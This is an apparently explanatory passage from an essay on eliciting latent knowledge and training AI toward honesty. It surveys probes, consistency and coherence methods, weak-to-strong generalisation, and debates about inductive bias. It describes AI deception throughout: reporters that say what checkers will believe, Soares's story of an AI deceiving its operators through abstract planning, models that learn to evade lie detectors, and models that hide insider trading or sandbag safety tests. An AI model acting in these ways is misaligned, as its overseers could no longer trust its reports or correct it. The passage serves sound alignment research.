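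Another proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator relies on one predictor's internal code, so changing that code would turn its answers into gibberish. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor. But a simulator could test for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it found a different one, which would earn it the same reward as the translator. This test would add little to the simulator if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws would.

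Lastly, people could compare answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a human. But training against such inconsistencies would favour any reporter whose answers look consistent under the checks people can apply, and producing such answers might also be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this last argument far from watertight.

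In early 2022 the center held a contest for further ideas, which drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* group them by the counterexample that defeats them:

| Preference for reporters that... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Give different answers when the video is the same but the predictor's state differs | The reporter picks at random among the stories that fit the video |
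| Give answers useful to a second AI | The reporter encodes information in answers that people can't check |
| Change their answers little when the predictor's state changes little | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Use few of the predictor's variables | Fewer variables may settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Work from a compressed version of the predictor's state | The compression keeps only a human's picture of the world, mistakes included |

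Most of these preferences depend on a side effect of translation, such as its length or speed, and for some possible predictors the human simulator would do better on that measure. Several of the penalties still make the human simulator harder to learn, and the counterexamples don't show that a real network would learn it. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50 percent.

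The Alignment Research Center later tried to identify a concept by the reason for a pattern in the data. *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Observers see only two sensors. The second fires 100 steps after the first on 0.01 percent of steps, a hundred times more often than by chance. Inside a model that predicts the sensors, the main reason for this pattern is a glider, a five-cell shape that travels across the grid. For each new case, a program would check whether that reason still accounts for what the sensors show. The same method could apply to the camera. In ordinary cases it shows a diamond because a diamond is there, and the program would raise an alarm if the prediction had some other cause.

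This approach assumes that the concept is the main cause of the pattern in the training cases and that the model contains that cause. Nobody has to label a case of undetectable tampering. But the method would also flag a glider that forms in an unusual way, so it may detect anything unusual instead of the absence of a glider. The center was unsure whether its proposed fix would work. It also judged that a preference for the simplest explanation works better than its other penalties, though not always.

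### Looking for a direction that behaves like truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried a consistency check on real models. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). The language model reads both versions, and the researchers record its internal activity for each. They subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from the activity for each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself is no longer an obvious difference.

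A small probe then turns the activity for each version into a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the version is true. Training adjusts the probe, but not the language model, to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is a penalty for indecision, since it is zero only if the probe gives one of the versions a probability of 0. The method needs both terms:

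| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Truth fits the loss because exactly one of "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" is true. A probe that read truth perfectly would output 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. That choice takes one bit of information from the labels.

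Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. A more relevant test put wrongly answered questions before each new question. One model, UnifiedQA, began to copy the mistakes, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy on the same model did not fall. A probe would have to stay accurate in this way to catch a model repeating human errors.

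The method assumes that the model represents truth in a form that a simple probe can read, and that few other features pass the same consistency check.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the second assumption is false. If *h* is any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter *k*, a probe can output *h* for the "Yes" version and 1 − *h* for the "No" version. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because *h* is 0 or 1 and so one of the two outputs is always 0. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign *h*, and all of them give a loss of zero.

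Real probes output values strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version of the result for imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer to a question differs from another rule's answer, the proof replaces each of the probe's two outputs *p* with 1 − *p*. Their sum still differs from 1 by the same amount. With a symmetrical version of the indecision penalty, the whole loss is unchanged, but the probe now follows the other rule.

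These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them all. The learner's inductive bias determines which probe training finds. To see what it favours, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to film reviews that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, had to judge as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

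In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's verdict. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may instead detect only whether two words in the prompt match. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text to be classified, but described her as always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes predicted her answer on those texts and the correct topic on the others.

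Consistency also seems to contribute little when the method works. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data varies most and ignores consistency. The two made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states that the method implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left in the model's activity after the averages are subtracted.

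Stricter checks would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but probably not Alice. A sensible person's beliefs also roughly obey the rules of logic, and representing them helps a model predict human text. One reply is that only a few features can resemble truth this closely, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Still, choosing from a list of even 1,000 would take only about 10 bits. A few labelled cases would eliminate Alice, but not "what the best-informed human would believe", because every label that people can supply agrees with it.

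### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 Burns and other researchers at OpenAI proposed an experiment to imitate people supervising a more capable AI. A small model stands in for the human and labels examples, with some mistakes. The researchers then train a larger pretrained model on those labels and test whether it does better than the small model, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an extra term in the training loss favoured keeping its own confident answers.

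The strong model must already have the concept, so that imperfect labels are enough to indicate which concept is wanted. Later work has kept this interpretation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the effect as eliciting features from latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes it to pretraining.

Whether the result carries over to human teachers depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If the mistakes are random, the model has to memorise each one as a separate exception, and the truth is still easier to learn. But people's mistakes follow patterns that a language model has seen in billions of sentences, so the model can fit both the right and the wrong labels by predicting what a human would say.

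### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the weak labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that the labels make sense together. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log *P*(label, given its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

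The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow one concept it recognises. The number α sets the balance between this sum and a penalty for simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct. Without the penalty, the model could score well by giving every example the same label, and on one dataset it almost always did.

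No computer can try every set of labels, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradiction in whichever way scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less and less often as the search goes on.

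The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with the accuracy of models trained on external labels and of contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Internal coherence | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
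| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers except in the third row, where they are individual people's judgements.

Two of these rows bear on truth and human belief. TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions, so a model that reported popular opinion would do badly on them. The model did well, but a model that reported what a well-informed person believes would have done equally well. The blog posts are a cleaner test because five human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time, and a model that had learned to predict their guesses would have scored about the same. The model scored nearly 80 percent, which shows that the method can do better than human judges, at least when the prompt names the concept and there is no strong rival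 concept.

Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way and used them to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with professional human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Claude model did the scoring, using standards it learned in ordinary training, so this result is weaker evidence about truth than the blog posts are.

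Wen and colleagues built one task to make the method fail. The prompt asked only which of two poems was better, but the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of coherence maximisation and some related methods. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over whole patterns of answers, and maximising coherence as choosing the pattern with the shortest description under that prior. On this account, pretraining determines which patterns have short descriptions. Most pretraining text records what people believe, so a pattern that follows human opinion could have a short description too.

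### When something else is more salient

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when truth has such a competitor. They compared several ways of prompting or probing Llama models without labels, including contrast-consistent search and a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute and labels about as accurately. They also tested whether probes trained with labels on an easy task would generalise to a hard one.

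Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the mark was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. They suggest that this order reflects how salient each feature is to the model.

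A second dataset consisted of public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt named the intended concept by asking whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

The methods also did poorly when malicious cases were rare. The researchers tested whether they could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99 percent safe. They scored each ranking by how often it put a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method trained on this data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-weight model, which suggests that the model has a fairly general representation of truth. The same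 kind of probe scored only 0.67 on an 8-billion-weight model.

The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no factual answer, as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues tried to fix these failures by combining many probes, in case at least one tracked truth, and by adding labelled easy examples to the unlabelled hard ones. Each helped sometimes, but not reliably. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which may work better, although the weak-to-strong methods use a similar reward for confidence.

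Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the right answers and withheld them during training. Developers who need such a method don't have those answers. For example, a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people can't see might instead learn to predict what people would believe. It would then flag nothing, and the people checking it would agree that nothing was wrong.

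## Where the bias comes from, and whether it must be concrete

In an online exchange in 2023, an optimist asked why developers couldn't use biased training data to teach a model to avoid deception, even if deception is an unusually hard concept to learn. A sceptic replied, "whence the training data? And whence the bias?" The methods researchers have tried partly answer these questions. We may learn more from human children and pretrained language models, because both seem to acquire something like the concept of honesty without anyone defining it for them.

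### The demand for a concrete story

The sceptic complained that "inductive bias" and "training-data bias" are only labels for whatever would solve the problem. The sceptic could imagine a model becoming honest from an ordinarily huge amount of data only by making very strong assumptions about the structure of the problem. The optimist gave three answers, which appealed to poetry, the AI's other abilities, and people.

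Models' ability to write poetry shows that a bias can work even if nobody can describe it. But models learned this bias by predicting text, which also teaches them to lie, so the example doesn't help us find a bias towards honesty.

The appeal to other abilities was about consistency, since a story in which one kind of training works and the other fails assumes its conclusion. The two commenters were discussing a story in which an AI deceives its operators so that it can invent a microscopic machine. The optimist asked why, if training can make the AI care about that invention, we shouldn't also assume ten times as much honesty training beforehand. The AI's first thought about a deceptive trick might then be how to explain it to the operators.

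The sceptic answered that an invention is a concrete goal, whereas "avoid deception" forbids a large and varied category of behaviour. The source of the labels matters more than this difference in structure. A machine that doesn't work fails whatever anyone believes about it, while most labels for honesty depend on a checker's judgement. Structure can't be the whole difference, because "never use the letter e" also forbids a huge category of texts, and a program can label every one of them. The optimist is right that the story needs a reason for treating the two targets differently, but more of the same honesty training does not remove the difference. The sceptic compared such training to teaching a foreign language with ten times as many examples of a single sentence.

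### Do penalties teach only reflexes?

The only concrete plan the sceptic could think of was to write simple tests for deceptive thoughts and give the AI negative reward whenever a thought matches one. The sceptic expected this to produce reflexes, like flinching from a hot stove, rather than a lasting aim of being honest. An AI that later examined these reflexes would probably treat them as obstacles to its other goals and look for a way around them.

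In his 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares tells a story about an AI trained to avoid thoughts of misleading its operators. The AI restates its practical problem as an abstract one about graphs (networks of points and lines), solves that, and translates the solution back into a plan. The plan deceives the operators, although no step looked like a deceptive thought. Soares argues that deception often would help the AI reach its goals, and that a good general reasoner has many ways to discover this. He therefore considers early success weak evidence, because an AI that avoids obvious deception at an early stage may not yet be able to recognize the abstract kind.

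Soares thinks the problem can be solved in at least two ways. Developers can build an AI whose goals aren't better served by deceiving them, so that it can freely consider whether to deceive them and conclude that it shouldn't. Or they can make sure that its patterns of thought never combine to produce deception, which he thinks requires a deep understanding of those patterns. He wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* after researchers at large AI companies suggested to him that simply training an AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

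A third participant in the exchange thought the outcome was less certain. Touching a hot stove makes the thought of touching it unpleasant. The thought of wanting to touch it then becomes unpleasant too, so the person wants not to want it. Penalties for deception might spread in the same way. Competing goals can also coexist. Suppose an agent maximises log(*A*) + log(*B*), where *A* is the time it spends on the invention and *B* is the time it spends communicating honestly. It does best by dividing its time equally, and dropping *B* would be its worst choice, because log(*B*) falls without limit as *B* approaches zero. This example shows that a stable balance is possible, but not that training produces one.

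The same participant pointed out that if penalties make thoughts about deception unpleasant, the AI may also avoid asking whether its own plan is deceptive. Rewarding it for acting honestly might work better, because it would then have a reason to look for ways to communicate more clearly.

Experiments with language models partly support both sides. Rewarding bad answers in one field made models misbehave in others, so narrow training can change much more than a reflex. But Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour alone helped much less than answers that also discussed the assistant's values. By 2026, developers could choose from more concrete plans than the one the sceptic had in mind.

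### Are the edge cases the problem?

The sceptic also argued that deception has an irregular boundary. On this view, poetry is a compact shape that a learner can draw a sphere around, while deception has long spikes in all directions, so a learner can capture most of its volume and still miss the tips. Unlike mistakes at the edge of poetry, which are harmless, these mistakes can lead to dangerous behaviour, especially in a more capable system.

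Rare mistakes matter more when a system searches for the best plan. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one deceptive plan for every 10,000 plans it considers, and these mistakes are spread at random. If it considers a single plan, it will almost certainly judge that plan correctly. If it compares 50,000 plans, there is about a 99.3 percent chance that it will wrongly accept at least one deceptive plan. If deception helps that plan succeed, the search will tend to choose it.

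The picture of a spiky shape makes the problem look harder than it is in one respect. Developers don't need the exact boundary if they can accept a model that avoids doubtful cases, for example by declining to give a compliment it doesn't mean. Such a model is a little less useful but no more dangerous. The sceptic replied that nobody can draw a simple outline guaranteed to contain every spike.

The picture also wrongly places the danger in the spikes. A model that has learned to say what a checker will believe might call a bridge sound after working out that it isn't. Anyone who knew the facts would call this a lie, so it is a central case of deception. The training data misses it only because the checker is mistaken. Examples of white lies and misleading truths would teach a model more about the boundary of deception, but would not help with cases like the bridge.

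### Three meanings of "concrete"

Requiring a bias to be concrete can mean at least three things: that someone must define the intended concept, that someone must identify the rival concept to exclude, or only that someone must turn the bias into steps a developer can carry out. The table compares what people had to supply for ten of the methods researchers have tried.

| Method | What people supplied | Did they define the intended concept? | Did they identify the rival? |
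|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin (Langosco and colleagues) | A reward, and levels with the coin elsewhere | Yes, in code | Yes |
| Searching for high-regret levels (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | A reward that is right on every level | Yes, in code | No |
| Short attention window (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues) | The number of past positions that Newton's law needs | In part | No |
| Distilling a prior (McCoy and Griffiths) | Building blocks for rules | No | No |
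| Predicting descriptions (Kumar and colleagues) | Descriptions of individual boards | No | No |
| Penalising features (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | A model that had learned the rival, 44 prompts, and judges | No | Yes, by example |
| Labelling disagreements (Lee and colleagues) | Unlabelled cases and a few labels | No | No |
| Inoculation (Tan and colleagues) | A sentence describing the unwanted trait | No | Yes, in words |
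| Documents before examples (Li, Wichers and colleagues; Baines and colleagues) | A written specification, made into documents | Yes, in words | No |
| Coherent labels (Wen and colleagues) | A question naming the concept, and checks for contradictions | No | No |

In six of the ten, nobody defined the intended concept, so a definition is not always necessary. For example, crowd workers described a board as "like an uneven U shape" and passed on their sense of pattern without having to explain it.

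In four of those six, nobody identified the rival either. In Lee and colleagues' method, the network found a rival rule by itself, and people only labelled the cases where the two rules disagreed. These cases refute the claim that someone always has to name the rival. But all four methods have trouble when the rival is "say what the checker will believe". The people who label the disagreements or write the descriptions share the checker's mistaken beliefs, and the building blocks and the checks for contradictions don't separate what is true from what people believe. Someone probably does have to notice when the source of the labels is itself part of the rival concept.

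People have noticed this particular rival, which partly answers the question of where the training data could come from. Developers can create mistaken checkers on purpose. They could give a checker half of the documents in a case, keep the other half, and ask questions that can't be answered correctly without the missing half. They would then know the right answer in cases where the checker is wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed only 44 prompts to find the features to penalise, so even a small supply of such cases might be useful. These cases would still not rule out "say what the best-informed person would believe".

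Every method in the table is concrete in the weakest sense, that a developer must be able to carry out the steps, so this sense doesn't favour one kind of bias over another. But it is close to what the sceptic asked for, an account detailed enough for others to look for the point where it fails. Training on documents about a specification meets that request, and Baines and colleagues found a point where it fails.

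All these researchers also needed a way to check the result, which the table leaves out. They used levels with a moved coin, orbits with a known law, or questions with known answers. So the bias itself can be vague, but researchers need concrete cases where the intended concept and its rivals differ.

### From low-level bias to motives

Another doubt about concreteness came up in a separate online discussion, where a commenter asked whether "inductive bias" can be more than a metaphor when applied to something like scheming. A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In machine learning, the term usually refers to things like a preference for smooth functions or for texture over shape. The researcher who answered agreed that it usually refers to something lower-level than scheming, and said he tries not to use it for that reason. He preferred to study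 directly which tendencies a model acquires and how firmly they stick, and suspected that a model learns a behaviour more easily if its existing circuits already do something similar.

Low-level preferences can have high-level results. An agent that favours simple features may move to the right instead of looking for a coin, and a small change to the weights may be enough to make a model harmful on every subject. But researchers explained both results after they had seen them. Predicting scheming from a low-level bias is much harder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of argument that try. The first is that we don't know which goals training favours, so we should be fairly worried about scheming. The second is that training favours simplicity and schemers can have simpler goals. Critics of simplicity arguments object that results about Turing machines, which are idealised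 computers, need not apply to neural networks. We also can't test the simplicity argument without a measure of how simple scheming is for a particular network.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a theory that does connect the two levels, at least for an idealised learner. They compare a simple solution that developers don't want with a complex solution that is right and fits the training data slightly better. The learner is Bayesian, so it spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network's weights according to how well each fits the data. The simple solution has an advantage because more settings come close to it. With *n* training examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as:

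*n* / ln *n* < *c* / *g*

Here *c* is how much more complex the right solution is, and *g* is how much lower its average error is. The local learning coefficient measures complexity, and it is low if many small changes to the weights barely increase the error.

If *c* is 50 and *g* is 0.01, the learner prefers the wrong solution until it has seen about 55,000 examples. If *g* is 0.001, because fewer examples distinguish the two solutions, it needs about 670,000. Developers can therefore get the wrong behaviour from training data that singles out the right behaviour as the best, because they stopped too early.

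If every example is ambiguous, *g* is zero and the learner prefers the simple solution however much data it sees. More data strengthens this preference, since the odds in favour of the simple solution grow in proportion to *n*ᶜ. With *c* equal to 2, ten times as many ambiguous examples multiply the odds by 100. The odds grow because each solution is a region of slightly different networks, and additional data rules out the imperfect versions of the complex solution faster than those of the simple one. Ambiguous examples would leave the odds unchanged if each concept were a single exact rule, as in the coin example.

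The formula holds for large *n* and under technical conditions, and developers train networks in small steps, not by Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers moved first towards a simpler solution and later towards a more complex one, much as the theory predicts. But the simpler solution generalised and the complex one only memorised the training tasks, so the same bias can work for or against developers.

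Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect a bias toward simplicity to be harmful when the target is human values. Even a constitution with thousands of pages of specifications may leave much simpler shortcuts that comply with it on most training inputs. Methods that shrink a finished model to run on a phone or a robot may make this worse, because they give up some accuracy for simplicity. Ordinary data can also contain true patterns that are dangerous to learn. For example, a highly capable AI might notice that people make worse decisions than it does and sideline them without ever openly contradicting them. The paper argues for these risks but reports no new experiments on them.

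They conclude that developers who shape data need a theory of how data shapes a network's internal structure, which is a stronger requirement than any of the three meanings of "concrete". They compare today's methods to early steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error. Accidents followed when engineers raised temperatures and pressures, and they needed a theory of heat to make the engines safe. The comparison also shows that people can get far without a theory if they stay within conditions they have tested. A developer who relies on an unexplained bias towards honesty is in the same position, and cases where the checker is mistaken lie outside the tested conditions.

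### What genes can specify

The optimist's third answer was that avoiding deception "does work in humans". The sceptic replied that people are born with the necessary biases and deceive one another anyway. The sceptic thereby concedes that some physical process has produced a bias towards honesty, even if an unreliable one, which raises the question of how much that process had to specify.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying each connection's target takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so a full list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded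 that genes must specify general rules for wiring a brain. He also stressed how much animals can do soon after birth, which suggests that these compact rules carry a strong bias.

The genome has room for a definition of honesty, since a 600-character one takes 4,800 bits, less than a millionth of the genome. So the same limit doesn't support the optimist's argument that genes are too short to encode anything very unnatural, and that the human bias towards honesty therefore can't be very precise. The real obstacle is that such a definition uses words like "believe" and "mislead", and a newborn's brain does not yet contain the concepts they refer to.

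In a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner made a general argument from this obstacle. A person learns the concept of deception during life, and the cells that represent it are probably not in the same place in every brain. Genes therefore can't specify where to attach a bad feeling to the concept. They can attach rewards to signals whose wiring is fixed, such as sweetness or pain, and they can influence how the brain learns in general. Turner inferred that most human values must develop from fairly simple inborn rewards and a lifetime of learning.

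Genes can also influence which data a child learns from. Newborn babies turn towards patterns that resemble faces, which gives them much more data about people. In machine-learning terms, the genes supply both an inductive bias and a data bias, without specifying what a person is or which concepts a child might confuse with one.

The sceptic accepted that genes encode only stand-ins such as empathy and the urge to return favours, but saw this as a reason not to copy them, because these feelings "break all the time, for all sorts of reasons". The optimist had claimed that human social biases survive disturbance well. The sceptic answered that nearly everyone grows up in similar conditions, so there is little evidence about how these biases respond to large changes. That seems right, and a model becoming much more capable than its checkers would be a large change.

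Children also get evidence that a model in training may lack. When a child lies about a broken toy, a sister may have seen it break, and friends who discover a lie weeks later can still stop trusting the liar. Children therefore get some labels for events that a parent misjudged at the time. Natural selection also tested the inborn rewards against real consequences, but it selected for reproduction, not honesty, so people probably kept some talent for lying. The human case is therefore good evidence that a vague, compact bias can lead most learners close to a concept that nobody has defined, but poor evidence that they would stay close to it if no one could ever catch them.

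The optimist hoped that billions of human examples would help researchers reverse-engineer the process, and the sceptic asked, "Billions of examples of what?" People's behaviour shows what the process produces but not the inborn rewards, and researchers can't raise children with different rewards to compare the results.

### A concept that needs only a pointer

A pretrained language model has an advantage over a newborn because it has already learned from a great deal of text about honesty and deception, so fine-tuning might only have to point it to the right concept. DavidW, a forum writer who doubts that models will become deceptive, argues that a model already has the concepts it needs to understand the intended goal after pretraining. He also questions how a model could understand its own situation at that stage, since hardly any internet text is relevant to it. If he is right, fine-tuning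 can point the model to the intended goal before it knows enough to scheme. That order is less certain for newer models, whose pretraining text is likely to include much more about language models and how developers train them.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect a model to have the right concept. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but only a few summaries of them, such as temperature and pressure, matter to anything at a distance. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarised this way, and that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries because they are useful for prediction. If human concepts are among these summaries, a model's concepts should largely match ours.

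The evidence that networks converge is mixed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. They also cite a counterexample by Chughtai and colleagues, who trained small networks on a problem from algebra. The networks all learned solutions from the same family, but the specific solution varied with each network's random starting weights.

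Even if honesty is a natural abstraction, the hypothesis does not favor it over its main rival, the concept of what people will believe. Anyone who deals with other speakers benefits from knowing whether they say what they believe. But predicting what people will do also requires knowing what they will believe, so the rival concept is at least as natural. A model that has both concepts still needs a pointer that picks out only one of them.

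Deception detectors are a practical test of whether such a pointer exists. Researchers train a linear probe to separate honest from deceptive answers, then try it on kinds of deception absent from its training data. They can get the training labels by instructing the model to lie about simple facts, so no checker has to judge a hard case. If the probe also detects other kinds of lies, the model probably has a fairly general representation of deception.

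In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using simple role-playing scenarios and instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The best probe ranked deceptive answers above honest ones between 96 and 99.9 percent of the time. When set to raise false alarms on only 1 percent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

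*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a broader test later that year, was less encouraging. It contains more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about, such as facts about the world or the model itself. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds, especially lies that a reader could not have recognised from the conversation alone, which are the ones a developer with mistaken checkers most needs to catch.

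The results from 2026 are mixed too. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparing numbers, and it transferred fairly well to malicious commands in a large model but much less well in a small one. Detectors may also respond to the villains and high stakes that often accompany deception, and a good result on one new kind of lie can't rule this out if that kind shares those features.

A detector may also miss the rival concept because there is nothing for it to detect. A probe trained on instructed lies detects whatever happens inside a model when it makes a statement it represents as false. A model that has learned to predict what a checker will believe may never compare its answer with the truth. Developers would have to test the detector on a model deliberately trained this way.

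If a detector works, developers can also use it to choose training data. In a method called SOLiD, a lie detector flags suspicious candidate answers for closer checking during labelling. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that in some reinforcement-learning runs, models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85 percent of the time. If the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept the model close to its starting point, the models became honest instead. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, without trying out new ones, deceived less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates.

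Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) have since studied the method across scales in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The detector supplies a data bias that nobody has to put into words, because the bias comes from the model's own representation of lying. But the closer checking still requires someone who can find out what is true.
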